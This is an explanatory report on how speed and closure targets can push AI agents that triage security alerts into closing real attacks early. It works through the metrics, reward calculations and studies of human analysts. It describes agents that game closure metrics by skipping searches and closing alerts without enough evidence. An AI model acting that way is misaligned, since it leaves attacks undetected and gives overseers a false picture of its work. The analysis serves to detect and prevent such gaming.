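# Metric gaming risks when AI agents triage security alerts

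## How security alerts are triaged and measured

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts with alerts, which are records that a detection rule or statistical model produces when it finds activity that might be an attack. Triage is the first decision on an alert, either to close it as harmless or to escalate it to a person for fuller investigation. Junior analysts have traditionally triaged alerts with some help from scripts, and AI agents now triage some of them too. An agent here is a program built around a large language model that can run searches and other tools and choose its next step from the results.

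Managers and vendors often judge triage by how quickly alerts close and how many close without a person's help. Both figures improve when an agent closes an alert without investigating it properly, even if the alert signalled a real attack. Metric gaming means improving a figure in a way that fails its purpose, whether or not anyone intends to cheat. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of the same effect in human staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*.

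### One alert, from log to decision

Suppose an employee signs in from London at nine in the morning, and forty minutes later someone signs in to the same account from Singapore. Both sign-ins are logged, and a security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects these logs with others from across the network in one searchable place. The platform then compares the entries with a baseline of normal activity and runs rules and filters over them, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains. A match raises an alert. If the rules are too weak, a real attack raises no alert, and triage cannot catch it. The missed attacks that matter here are those that did raise an alert, which a person or an automated system then closed.

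Microsoft calls the London and Singapore alert "Impossible Travel". According to Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, it is triggered when one user is active in two places within less time than the journey should take. The product spends seven days learning a new user's usual locations before it raises alerts about new ones. It ignores a pair of sign-ins if both addresses are trusted, for instance because the company has tagged both as its own, but not if only one is.

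The alert then joins a tier-1 analyst's queue. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier-1 analysts, who are often junior, triage alerts. Tier-2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier-3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for attackers that no alert has exposed.

The analyst has to choose between a few explanations for the Singapore login. The employee may have flown there earlier, with a phone that reconnected to the company's mail service only on landing. The address may belong to an approved VPN (a service that routes traffic through another location) that nobody has registered in the product. Or somebody may have stolen the password. The analyst can read the account's activity log, look for a large download from the new location and ask the user's manager about travel. Microsoft advises dismissing the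 alert if the analyst can confirm the travel or the VPN, and suspending the account and resetting the password if the analyst can confirm that the location is unlikely for this user.

The guidance asks for confirmation before a dismissal as well as before a suspension. An analyst who recognises a frequent traveller's name and closes the alert at once has skipped that step. This is premature closure, even if the traveller really was in Singapore, because the analyst closed the alert before the evidence justified treating it as harmless.

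Such guesses are usually right because the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is very low. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large centre in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

### Why a closed alert stays closed

When tier 1 escalates an alert, tier 2 reviews it. If the escalation was a mistake, tier 2 loses some time and closes the alert. An alert that tier 1 wrongly closes may receive no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, and the attack then continues undetected.

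The software's design adds to this. Microsoft's customers work through their alerts in the Defender portal, where, according to Microsoft, the default queue lists only new and in-progress alerts from the last seven days. The portal also groups related alerts into incidents, and by default it shows only new and in-progress incidents. Analysts can still search for closed alerts, but they need a reason to do so.

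Closing an alert can also affect later alerts. Once an analyst has traced the Singapore login to an approved VPN, Microsoft recommends adding the VPN's addresses to the product's settings. For a related alert about logins from unfamiliar countries, it recommends excluding a user known to be at that location. Analysts can also consult a record of how colleagues resolved similar alerts. This saves work when the closure was right, but after a mistaken closure, the intruder's next login may raise no alert, or may raise one that analysts have a precedent for closing.

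### From scripts to agents

Security teams closed alerts automatically before they had AI agents. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are predefined sequences of steps for particular kinds of event. Microsoft documents a small automation of this type for travel alerts. If the user has turned on an out-of-office message and their account has no high-risk tag, the automation treats the alert as legitimate travel and resolves it.

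An attacker who signs in as someone who is on holiday may meet both of the rule's conditions. But the rule is two lines long, so a reviewer can find this gap by reading it, and the script makes the same two checks every time.

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an AI agent that starts with the alert's own details and ends the investigation there if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it looks up addresses and files in threat-intelligence databases, checks when the network first recorded them, and reconstructs which program started which. It then identifies what information is still missing, plans further searches and runs them. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The agent returns a verdict of true or false positive, with a confidence level and a written explanation.

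When triaging the Singapore login, such an agent might search for earlier sign-ins from the same address, find none, and then check whether anyone had set up mail forwarding after the login. On another run, it might find the out-of-office message and stop. Older automated systems can also use a good deal of context, but Tsegai and colleagues note that they follow a procedure fixed in advance and do not select further evidence to gather when what they have is insufficient. A script runs all its checks however its owners measure it, but an agent can vary how much it investigates, so training or instructions that reward speed can lead it to run fewer checks.

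The agent's written explanation helps a reviewer check the reasons it gives, but it is much less help in spotting a search that the agent never ran. In a small demonstration in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a language model closed an alert about suspicious client software because the traffic came from an automated build system and carried no malicious indicators, both of which a reviewer can check.

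### What the agent may do with its verdict

A verdict's consequences depend on how the customer connects it to other tools. In an example from Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, a true-positive verdict can lead to isolating a machine or blocking a user. A false-positive verdict can close the alert if confidence is high, or send it to an analyst for a second check if confidence is low or medium.

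Three levels of agent authority matter for metric gaming. Some agents only advise, and a person makes the decision. Others can close alerts they judge harmless. Microsoft, for example, sells a triage agent that resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves those it classifies as true positives open for an analyst. Analysts therefore see the agent's false alarms in their ordinary work, but they see the attacks it missed only if they search for them. Agents with the most authority also act on systems, for example by disconnecting a machine.

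Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, divide this range more finely, into five levels modelled on the scale for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: analysts do everything by hand.
- Level 1: the software scores alerts and recommends actions.
- Level 2: the software prepares responses and waits for approval of critical ones.
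- Level 3: agents carry out defined tasks under supervision, and analysts step in for exceptions.
- Level 4: agents run the operation, and people audit it periodically.

They place automatic dismissal of false positives at levels 2 and 3, with analysts still overseeing the dismissed alerts. An agent may therefore be closing alerts while it still needs permission to isolate a critical server. That ordering makes sense if the main worry is disruption, since isolating a server by mistake causes an outage that people notice, while closing the alert for a real attack causes none, at least at first.

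Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the trust placed in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. At full trust (T = 1), the second term is zero and autonomy is complete, however risky the task. Trust depends partly on the system's performance history. If the team uses a measure that overstates performance, the agent gets more autonomy than its actual performance justifies.

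For now, most teams seem to keep a person involved. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* reports a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, commissioned by a vendor of AI security software. About 40% of them, or only about a hundred respondents, already ran AI in their security operations centres. Within that group, 57% required a person to review every verdict before closure, 44% let the AI recommend steps that a person then carried out, and 30% let it take low-risk actions by itself.

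### Measures of speed, volume and agreement

Mean time to detect is the average time between the start of malicious activity and its discovery. Mean time to resolve (MTTR) is the average time from the opening of an alert or incident to its closing. Microsoft also uses "resolve" for the R in MTTR, but the Cloud Security Alliance uses "respond", and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* uses MTTR for mean time to triage. Closure rate can mean the share of alerts closed in a period or the share that the agent closed without a person, and vendors may report either.

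Dashboards are full of these numbers partly because software can calculate them automatically from timestamps and status fields. Microsoft's *Manage your SOC better with incident metrics* describes mean time to triage and mean time to resolve as metrics for managers. The accompanying workbook also shows incident counts and the classifications analysts chose when closing incidents. Google Cloud's *Monitor Triage and Investigation Agent (TIN) performance with dashboards* lists the agent's verdicts, the time it saved and how much it was used. None of these metrics counts attacks that an analyst or agent closed as harmless.

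The agreement rate comes closer to measuring quality. It is the share of alerts on which the agent's verdict matches an analyst's, and vendors often report it as "accuracy". Google Cloud calls it "verdict alignment" and compares its agent with human experts who investigate the same alert. The rate is only as reliable as the analysts' verdicts, because it still counts as agreement when agent and analyst both close the alert for a real attack. Nearly all alerts are harmless, so nearly all the agreement is on harmless alerts.

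"False-positive rate" has two common meanings. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious. Practitioners often use it to mean the share of all alerts that are false alarms, which describes the detection rules and can be very high before any triage takes place. From here on, this report uses the first definition, which describes the triage itself.

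### Measures that show missed attacks

Counting missed attacks requires sorting every alert by whether it was an attack and whether the agent escalated or closed it. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the agent escalated, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that the agent closed. A false positive (FP) is a harmless alert that the agent escalated, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless alert that the agent closed.

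Recall is the share of attacks that the agent escalated, and the false-negative rate is the share it closed, so the two add up to one. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were attacks. Negative predictive value is the share of closed alerts that were harmless.

These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 alerts, 10 are attacks. Agent A closes all 1,000 within seconds. Agent B spends several minutes on each alert and escalates 39, of which 9 are attacks and 30 are harmless.

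| Measure | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to resolve, closed alerts | | seconds | minutes |
| Closure rate | (TN + FN) / all alerts | 100% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all alerts | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 3.0% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 23.1% |
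| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 100% | 10% |

Agent A misses every attack, yet it beats agent B on time, closure rate, accuracy and false-positive rate. Its agreement rate would also be 99% if the analysts' verdicts were correct. Agent B's 39 escalations include nine of the ten attacks, but its precision looks poor because three in four of those escalations are false alarms.

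Negative predictive value, the share of closed alerts that were harmless, does favour agent B, but by less than one percentage point. The metric is easy to misread because 99% sounds like a good result. An agent that closes every alert scores one minus the base rate, which is 99.99% at the 0.01% base rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite. An agent's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for closing everything.

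Measuring recall exposes agent A, but recall can also be gamed, because an agent that escalates every alert has perfect recall and saves analysts no work. Tsegai and colleagues therefore insist on reading the false-negative rate together with the share of alerts that reach an analyst. They warn of the opposite extreme, a system that sends analysts no work because it dismisses every alert, and so misses every attack.

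Recall is hard to measure in practice because it requires knowing which closed alerts were attacks. Benchmark researchers already know this, but a working centre has to find out by reinvestigating a sample of closed alerts or by adding planted attacks to the queue, which are simulated or relabelled attacks that the team can track. Waiting for real attacks is slow. At a base rate of 0.01%, a centre would process about 100,000 alerts to see ten attacks, and with only ten, a single extra miss raises the false-negative rate by ten percentage points.

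## Why speed and closure targets favour early closing

Closing times and closure rates are much easier to measure than recall, so managers who need a target tend to choose one of them. Goodhart's law describes the risk of doing so. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

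Short closing times may well reflect good work before anyone sets a target, because a skilled analyst finds the right log quickly. Once there is a target, an analyst can also meet it by investigating less. Rapid7's *Metrics That Matter and Curtailing the Cobra Effect* describes a team that closes 75 of 100 alerts in bulk and spends 15 minutes on each of the other 25. The median closing time is zero and the mean is 3 minutes 45 seconds, although the team has not investigated any alert faster.

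Rapid7, a security company, suggests also tracking the upper quartile, the time that the slowest quarter of alerts reach or exceed, because it is harder to lower. This works only if the team investigates at least a quarter of its alerts. If the team closed 80 of the 100 in bulk, the upper quartile would be zero too.

### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a competent worker would let quality slip, which Goodhart's law does not. In one of its examples, a homeowner can easily measure whether a contractor finishes a renovation on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail.

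In the model, the contractor divides attention between unmeasured quality (t₁) and timely completion (t₂). The contractor finds effort equally burdensome on either task and will put in a certain amount without any bonus. Pay is αx + β, where x is measured timeliness, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed wage. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if t₁ is zero.

If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. If α is above zero, only attention to timeliness earns a bonus, so the contractor gives no attention to quality and the job becomes worthless. Penalising timeliness also fails, because the contractor then neglects it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract of this form is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who is indifferent to financial risk.

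In triage, closing time corresponds to timely completion and thoroughness to attention to detail. The conflict is sharper than in building work, because a contractor has to work harder to finish sooner, while an analyst can finish sooner by skipping checks. Speed and thoroughness can also complement each other, and the model shows that a bonus for one of two complementary tasks encourages the other. For example, a tool that collects an account's sign-in history automatically makes triage both faster and more thorough, and a time target might persuade a centre to buy one.

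An AI agent earns no wage, but its developers can reward it for speed in training, and its searches take time and computing power, so the pull towards the measured task still applies. The advice to pay no bonus applies less well, because it relies on a worker who does some good work unprompted, and a language model's behaviour without a speed reward depends on the rest of its training. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another may be more useful. For instance, a centre could give one agent a time target for collecting logs and let a second agent decide on the alerts without a time target.

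### The break-even probability

A reward scheme for triage needs four numbers. Let a be the reward for closing a harmless alert and b the reward for escalating one. Let c be the penalty for closing an attack and d the reward for escalating one. If p is the probability that the alert is an attack, given the evidence so far, the expected rewards are:

Close: (1 − p)a − pc

Escalate: (1 − p)b + pd

Closing pays more when (1 − p)(a − b) is greater than p(c + d), which rearranges to:

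p < (a − b) / (a − b + c + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The formula assumes that the scheme favours closing harmless alerts (a > b) and escalating attacks (c + d > 0). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule for two-way decisions with unequal costs and showed that the four numbers affect the decision only through one quantity, here the ratio of c + d to a − b. This ratio is how much more is at stake when the alert is an attack than when it is harmless.

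Two invented schemes show how far the break-even point can move:

| | Cautious scheme | Closure-driven scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for closing a harmless alert (a) | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for escalating a harmless alert (b) | 0 | −1 |
| Penalty for closing an attack (c) | 99 | 5 |
| Reward for escalating an attack (d) | 0 | 1 |
| Break-even probability | 1% | 25% |
| Expected reward for closing when p = 5% | −4.00 | 0.70 |
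| Expected reward for escalating when p = 5% | 0.00 | −0.90 |

If an alert has a 5% chance of being an attack, an agent that maximises its reward escalates it under the cautious scheme but closes it under the closure-driven one, even though it reads the evidence the same way in both cases.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a special case of the rule. It weights a missed attack at 10 and a false alarm at 1, which gives a break-even probability of 1/11, or about 9%. An accuracy target, which gives one point for each correct verdict and none for a wrong one, raises the break-even probability to 50%. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms use this threshold implicitly. An agent trained only to agree with correct analysts should therefore close an alert that has a 49% chance of being an attack.

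### The value of another search

An agent can also keep searching before it decides. Suppose it is about to close the alert about the Singapore login, but one more search, for new mail-forwarding rules, would settle whether the login was an attack. The search changes the outcome only if the login was an attack, in which case the agent avoids the penalty c and earns the reward d. The search is therefore worth running if the loss from running it, k, is less than p(c + d), where p is the probability of an attack.

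If the evidence so far gives a 0.5% chance of an attack, the search is worth 0.005 × 99 = 0.495 under the cautious scheme, but only 0.005 × 6 = 0.03 under the closure-driven one. If k is 0.1, the cautious agent searches, while the closure-driven agent closes the alert immediately. A time target raises k because each search prolongs the investigation. If the delay adds 0.5, k becomes 0.6 and the cautious agent also closes the alert without searching.

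An agent under time pressure can stop investigating by either escalating an alert or closing it. At the 0.01% base rate cited earlier, a typical alert starts far below the break-even probability of either scheme, so an agent that has found nothing yet does best to close it. MTTR targets strengthen this incentive if the clock keeps running on an escalated alert until an analyst finishes with it.

Quick closures can still be good ones. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) models a decision-maker who incurs a penalty for every unit of time spent gathering information and chooses when to stop. Its quick decisions are more likely to be correct than its slow ones, provided its starting beliefs are right, because strong evidence lets it stop early. The paper cites experiments in which people showed this pattern under normal conditions, but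 their slower answers were more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed. So a vendor could truthfully report that its agent's fastest closures are its most accurate, and a time target could still do harm by cutting short the difficult cases.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model agent to answer factual questions with a search tool. When they rewarded only correct answers, the agent searched too much. By step 50 of training it searched on nearly every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had already found enough to answer. A fixed penalty on searches cut their number sharply, but accuracy fell below that of the unpenalised agent and training collapsed at around step 250. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) likewise warns that strong penalties early in training can produce agents that avoid tools altogether.

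The penalty works like k in the calculation above, although factual questions are very different from security alerts. Tang and colleagues' remedy was to train the agent to answer correctly before penalising searches. Even then, they penalised only unnecessary searches, and only when the agent's answer was fully correct. Their method requires a known answer to every question, which a security team seldom has for the alerts it closes.

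### Closures that nobody checks

The penalty c applies only if somebody discovers that the closed alert was an attack. Let q be the share of wrong closures that are discovered. The rest look like correct closures and earn the reward a, so the average penalty for closing an attack falls from c to qc − (1 − q)a.

If 2% of wrong closures are discovered, the average penalty for a wrong closure in the cautious scheme falls from 99 to 0.02 × 99 − 0.98 × 1 = 1. The break-even probability rises from 1% to 50%, even though the reward scheme is unchanged.

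Rewarding the agent for escalating attacks is more reliable than penalising it for closing them. A scheme with no penalty for closed attacks (c = 0) and a reward of 99 for escalated ones (d = 99) has the same 1% break-even probability when every mistake is discovered, and the probability stays at about 1% when only 2% of mistakes are. Analysts already review escalated alerts, so they can credit the agent for any attacks they recognise among them.

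Learning theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". A learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple, and never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. In triage, the agent "tastes" an alert by escalating it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) compares this with full feedback. In one of its examples, adapted to triage, exactly one type of alert out of an endless list is an attack. With full feedback, an agent that closes everything makes one mistake, learns which type it was and never misses it again. Without feedback on closures, it would close that type every time. Even with the best possible strategy, the expected number of mistakes in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of alerts.

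Statisticians call a related problem selective labels. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this problem for models that also change the population they are applied to, so that each model influences the data available for the next. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail when labels are selective. Reweighting, for example, gives rare cases more influence, but if the team has closed every alert of some type without review, there are no reviewed cases to reweight. The same paper proposes using decisions on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. In triage, that would help where analysts are consistently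 right, but it would also copy any mistake they all make.

A bank knows that it has no repayment record for the people it turned down, but a security team's case system may show "false positive" beside an alert that nobody investigated properly. A developer can easily take that entry for a correct label, and an agent trained on such records learns to repeat their errors.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that could inherit errors in this way. The system rewrites a triage agent's instructions using analysts' past decisions at a large company. For each kind of alert, it accepts only instructions that lead the agent to escalate every alert that analysts escalated in a set of 100, a recall of 1.0 measured against the analysts' decisions. Among those, it picks the instructions with the highest accuracy. On later alerts, recall stayed at 1.0 in three of four scenarios and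 was 0.807 in the other.

Chen and colleagues state that these labels reflect the company's own risk tolerance and are not a universal ground truth. If an analyst closed a real attack, an agent that escalates it loses accuracy, so the selection favours instructions that close it, and measured recall remains perfect. As a safeguard, the team checks a sample of the agent's closures after deployment and reworks the instructions if it finds a missed attack. *CORTEX* (2025) describes another system, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically.

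### Four routes from a target to a decision

Speed and closure targets most familiarly encourage early closing through staff incentives. The National Cyber Security Centre's warning, cited earlier, was about staff whose managers count tickets and closing times. Palo Alto Networks' *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* (2020) describes MTTR as a fine metric for a network operations centre, where the goal is to keep systems running, but a potentially harmful one for a SOC. Nguyen and Chuvakin of Google write in *Achieving Autonomic Security Operations* (2022) that centres fixated on how long alerts take to address become faster but less effective.

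Staff targets also affect which alerts an agent has to triage and what it learns from. Rapid7 describes a centre that judged analysts by the number of alerts they triaged and let them veto new detection rules. The analysts tended to accept rules whose alerts they could dismiss quickly and reject rules whose alerts took longer to investigate, even if those rules caught more real attacks. An agent that later learned from the centre's records would be learning from many quick dismissals.

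Vendors have their own reasons to favour closing alerts. They may set the confidence level at which an agent closes an alert without a person, and they choose which results to advertise. *Security Theatre*, from the security provider Ontinue, reports that automation resolved 97% of the company's customer incidents in 2025, leaving about 3% for its experts. The 97% figure measures the work saved, and it would be just as high if some of the resolved incidents had been attacks.

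Economists have studied similar incentives in outsourced security, where the customer cannot see how hard the provider works. *Outsourcing Information Security* finds that hiring one provider to both prevent and detect breaches considerably weakens its incentive to detect them. One plausible reason is that each breach it finds may count against its own prevention work. Hiring a second provider for detection eases that problem but creates other conflicts of interest and loses the benefits of doing both jobs together, so the result can be worse. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* shows that the usual refund contract does not solve the problem when neither customer nor provider can observe the other's effort. Both analyses predate today's triage agents, but a customer who buys an agent has the same trouble seeing how thoroughly it investigates. Reputation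 should discipline vendors somewhat, but only if customers learn about missed attacks.

In training, developers turn a, b, c, d and the search cost into a reward. An agent that has learned to close alerts early may keep doing so for every customer, including those who never ask for speed.

Finally, a customer can give a running agent a target without retraining it, for example by telling it to resolve 90% of alerts by itself or by supplying past cases in which analysts closed similar alerts. Instructions can also discourage early closing. Tsegai and colleagues tell their agent that it may close an alert if the evidence shows that the activity was harmless or if the alert itself contains no sign of an attack, but not merely because its searches found nothing to corroborate an attack.

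The remedy depends on whether the pressure to close alerts early comes from a quota in the agent's instructions or from its training, because retraining the agent leaves the quota in place and deleting the quota does not undo what the agent learned.

### Telling gaming from plain error

An agent that closes an alert about a real attack may have misread a log, a mistake it would also make without a closure target. Testers can check whether the target is the cause, without establishing what the agent intended, by giving it the same alerts and evidence with and without a reward for closing. If the agent closes more real attacks when closing is rewarded, the target caused the increase.

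A tester can run this comparison in two ways. In one, the agent receives a fixed set of evidence and only decides whether to close the alert, so any change in its closures comes from a change in how much evidence it requires. In the other, the agent gathers the evidence itself and the tester also counts its searches, which shows whether it stops looking sooner. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so the tester needs to repeat each version many times. Comparing a centre's closures before and after it introduces a target gives much weaker evidence, because detection rules and attacks change over the same period.

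More closures are not enough to show gaming. The unpenalised agent in Tang and colleagues' experiment wasted about half its searches, and a target that removed only those would be an improvement. Testers therefore need to include known attacks and check whether the agent had enough evidence for each closure. Tang and colleagues' comparison is similar in form to such a test, since they kept the task the same and changed the reward. The penalised agent searched less and answered less accurately.

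### Why theory cannot give the size of the effect

Switching from the cautious scheme to the closure-driven one changes the agent's decision only for alerts with a 1% to 25% probability of being an attack. At a base rate of 0.01%, a million alerts contain about 100 attacks. If 1,000 of the alerts fall in that range, with an average probability of 5%, the agent closes about 50 more attacks. If only 20 do, it closes about one more. A centre cannot work out from the formula which of these cases describes its own queue.

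The calculations also assume an agent that estimates probabilities well and maximises its expected reward, and a language model told to close alerts quickly may do neither. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the penalty for delay can vary freely during a decision, any stopping rule is optimal under some pattern of penalties. Depending on that pattern, even an ideal agent could ignore a time target almost entirely or close every alert immediately.

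## What human-run security teams show

Human analysts worked to ticket and time targets for years before AI agents joined them, so their teams are the natural place to look for evidence of how large the effect of metric gaming is. Most of that evidence is expert advice, surveys and accounts of intrusions.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

In April 2026, Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in a blog post that the wrong measures can make a security operations centre (SOC) ineffective. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports that he objects to judging a SOC by the ticket measures of an IT service desk. An employee whose laptop still does not work will complain if the service desk closes the ticket, but an intruder will not complain if a SOC wrongly closes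 an alert.

Chismon would have a security team report only two figures to anyone outside it, the time to detect an attack and the time to respond to it. Both resemble MTTR but measure only attacks, so closing a thousand harmless alerts in a second each changes neither. Attacks seldom get far enough into a well-defended network to be timed, so Chismon recommends staging them, using either a "red team" that works covertly or a "purple team" that works openly with the defenders.

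Even these averages can mislead, because an attack that nobody detects has no detection time. If a red team stages five attacks and the SOC catches two, each in ten minutes, the mean time to detect is ten minutes. A manager who sees only that figure will not learn that the SOC missed three attacks.

Managers may still count tickets to check the service's health each week. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chismon says they should not report those counts outwards, and arguably should not show them to analysts either. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to record its closure rate but keep the figure out of its instructions and its training reward.

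Some of his other suggestions can be gamed too. He would track how complete the team's notes on attackers are, which threat reports analysts have read and acted on, and which certificates they hold. An analyst can improve all of these without getting better at spotting attacks. He also wants hard limits on false alarms from each detection rule. Such a limit greatly reduces noise for analysts, but a strict one also removes rules that catch a few real attacks among many false alarms.

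The case for the NCSC's position rests on professional experience, including that of analysts who call themselves "ticket monkeys", rather than on a count of attacks missed under a ticket target. The same is true of the Rapid7 story about analysts who favoured rules whose alerts they could dismiss quickly. The security centre in that story also judged its data scientists by how many detection rules they wrote, which gave them a reason to write many rules, good or bad. Rapid7's author does not accuse anyone of cheating and ranks the centre among the more effective ones they have worked with.

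### Reading measures in pairs

Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* is less critical of the common metrics. Forrester, a research company that advises businesses on technology, considers any single metric useless but finds metrics informative when paired with related ones. Its example pairs detection accuracy with mean time to detect. A team that detects quickly but inaccurately has time to gather more context before it raises an alert. A team that detects accurately but slowly may be able to raise alerts sooner.

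A practitioner writing for the Cloud Security Alliance also defends the standard time measures, as long as the team sets quality standards and checks its work against them.

Pairing metrics helps only if gaming one makes the other worse. In the earlier example, a manager could pair closing time with closure rate, accuracy or false-positive rate and still prefer agent A, which closed every alert. Pairing closing time with recall would expose the problem immediately.

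Rapid7 proposes a combined measure that has this weakness. It is essentially the number of real attacks that analysts find per hour of review. Suppose 100 alerts include ten attacks. If analysts spend ten minutes on each alert and find all ten attacks, they find 0.6 an hour. If they spend four minutes on each alert and miss two attacks, they find 1.2 an hour, so the score doubles. Rapid7 admits that its formula ignores the cost of missed attacks and calls this "an obvious absurdity", but accepts it to keep the demonstration simple.

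Workload figures carry less risk when managers use them as a warning rather than a target. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, considers 8 to 13 events per analyst per hour reasonable, or roughly five to seven and a half minutes each. At 100 an hour, analysts have 36 seconds per event and will rush some investigations and ignore other events. The company treats the higher number as a sign that analysts are overwhelmed, although a manager with a closure target would welcome it. It also advises against using the figure to compare employees.

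### Eleven analysts and their manager

Gwavava and Morin, in *Mismatched SOCs* (2025), compared analysts' scores on common metrics with their manager's opinion of them. They studied a university SOC where eleven students worked part-time as tier-1 analysts. They ranked the students on MTTR, tickets closed, tickets weighted by severity, and average time spent on false positives, then added up each student's ranks.

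They also interviewed the SOC manager and the university's chief information security officer about what they expected of an analyst. They used the answers to write nine statements about qualities such as work ethic, technical proficiency, collaboration and openness to feedback. The manager then rated every student on each statement, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

Across all eleven students, the metrics were almost unrelated to the manager's ratings. The published ranks have a correlation of about −0.1, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. One student came first on both the metrics and the manager's ratings, but the two with the worst metrics came second and fourth in the manager's ratings, and a student who tied for second on the metrics came ninth.

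Speed counted heavily in the total because fast students gained on both MTTR and time spent on false positives. The two measures ranked the eleven students in exactly the same order. Faster students tended to get worse ratings from the manager, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the speed ranking and the manager's. With only eleven people, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

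The fastest student ranked eighth for tickets closed and ninth for severe tickets closed. Gwavava and Morin suggest that this student may have picked easy tickets. The student who ranked first on both of those counts ranked only eighth for speed. Both patterns fit Palo Alto Networks' warning that analysts ranked by incident counts may "cherry pick" quick incidents, although the fastest student here did well on speed, not on ticket count.

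Gwavava and Morin conclude that the metrics capture technical proficiency but miss qualities such as curiosity and collaboration. But in their study, the manager gave all four students with the worst metrics the highest rating for technical proficiency that anyone received, which casts doubt on whether the metrics capture it.

The study shows that a ranking by speed and volume can differ greatly from an informed judgement of who does the job well. It cannot show that the ranking led anyone to close an alert about a real attack, because nobody counted missed attacks and every student worked under the same arrangements. One manager's opinion is also an imperfect measure of performance. The manager may, for example, have given helpful colleagues too much credit.

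### Alert fatigue and unread alerts

An analyst with no performance target to meet may also close an alert about a real attack because the last thousand alerts like it were harmless. Security staff call this alert fatigue, the loss of attention caused by constant false alarms.

Before language model agents took on triage, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about false alarms (*99% False Positives*, 2022). Many of the alerts that analysts called false alarms were correct detections of legitimate activity, so faulty rules were only part of their complaint. For example, an alert may fire when an administrator runs a tool that attackers also use. To close it safely, an analyst has to know that the administrator really was at work, because the same alert a week later may come from an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password.

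Interviews can explain why analysts dismiss alerts, but they cannot show how many of those alerts were real attacks. Surveys have larger samples but a similar problem. Cyberrey's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* (2026) cites the 2026 SOC survey by SANS, a security training organisation, which had 444 qualified responses. In that survey, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts, which come from software on individual computers, among the most frequent triggers for a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts, and 63% named evidence from analysts' own hunting. Hunting gives many teams a second chance to catch attacks that triage missed, but responses more often start with alerts.

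Estimates of how many alerts go unexamined mostly come from companies with something to sell:

- Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023. They reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day and said they could not deal with 67% of them.
- Anderson (2025), a marketing manager at the security company Darktrace, puts the share that analysts can address at only about 10%, without giving a method.
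- MSP Channel's *‘Busywork’* reports a survey in which 55% of respondents had too many false positives. It adds that overloaded teams often simply ignore alerts.

These figures put the share of alerts examined between a tenth and a third. A larger backlog strengthens the case for buying triage software, and analysts can only estimate how many alerts they never opened. "Cannot deal with" may also include alerts that someone looked at briefly but didn't pursue.

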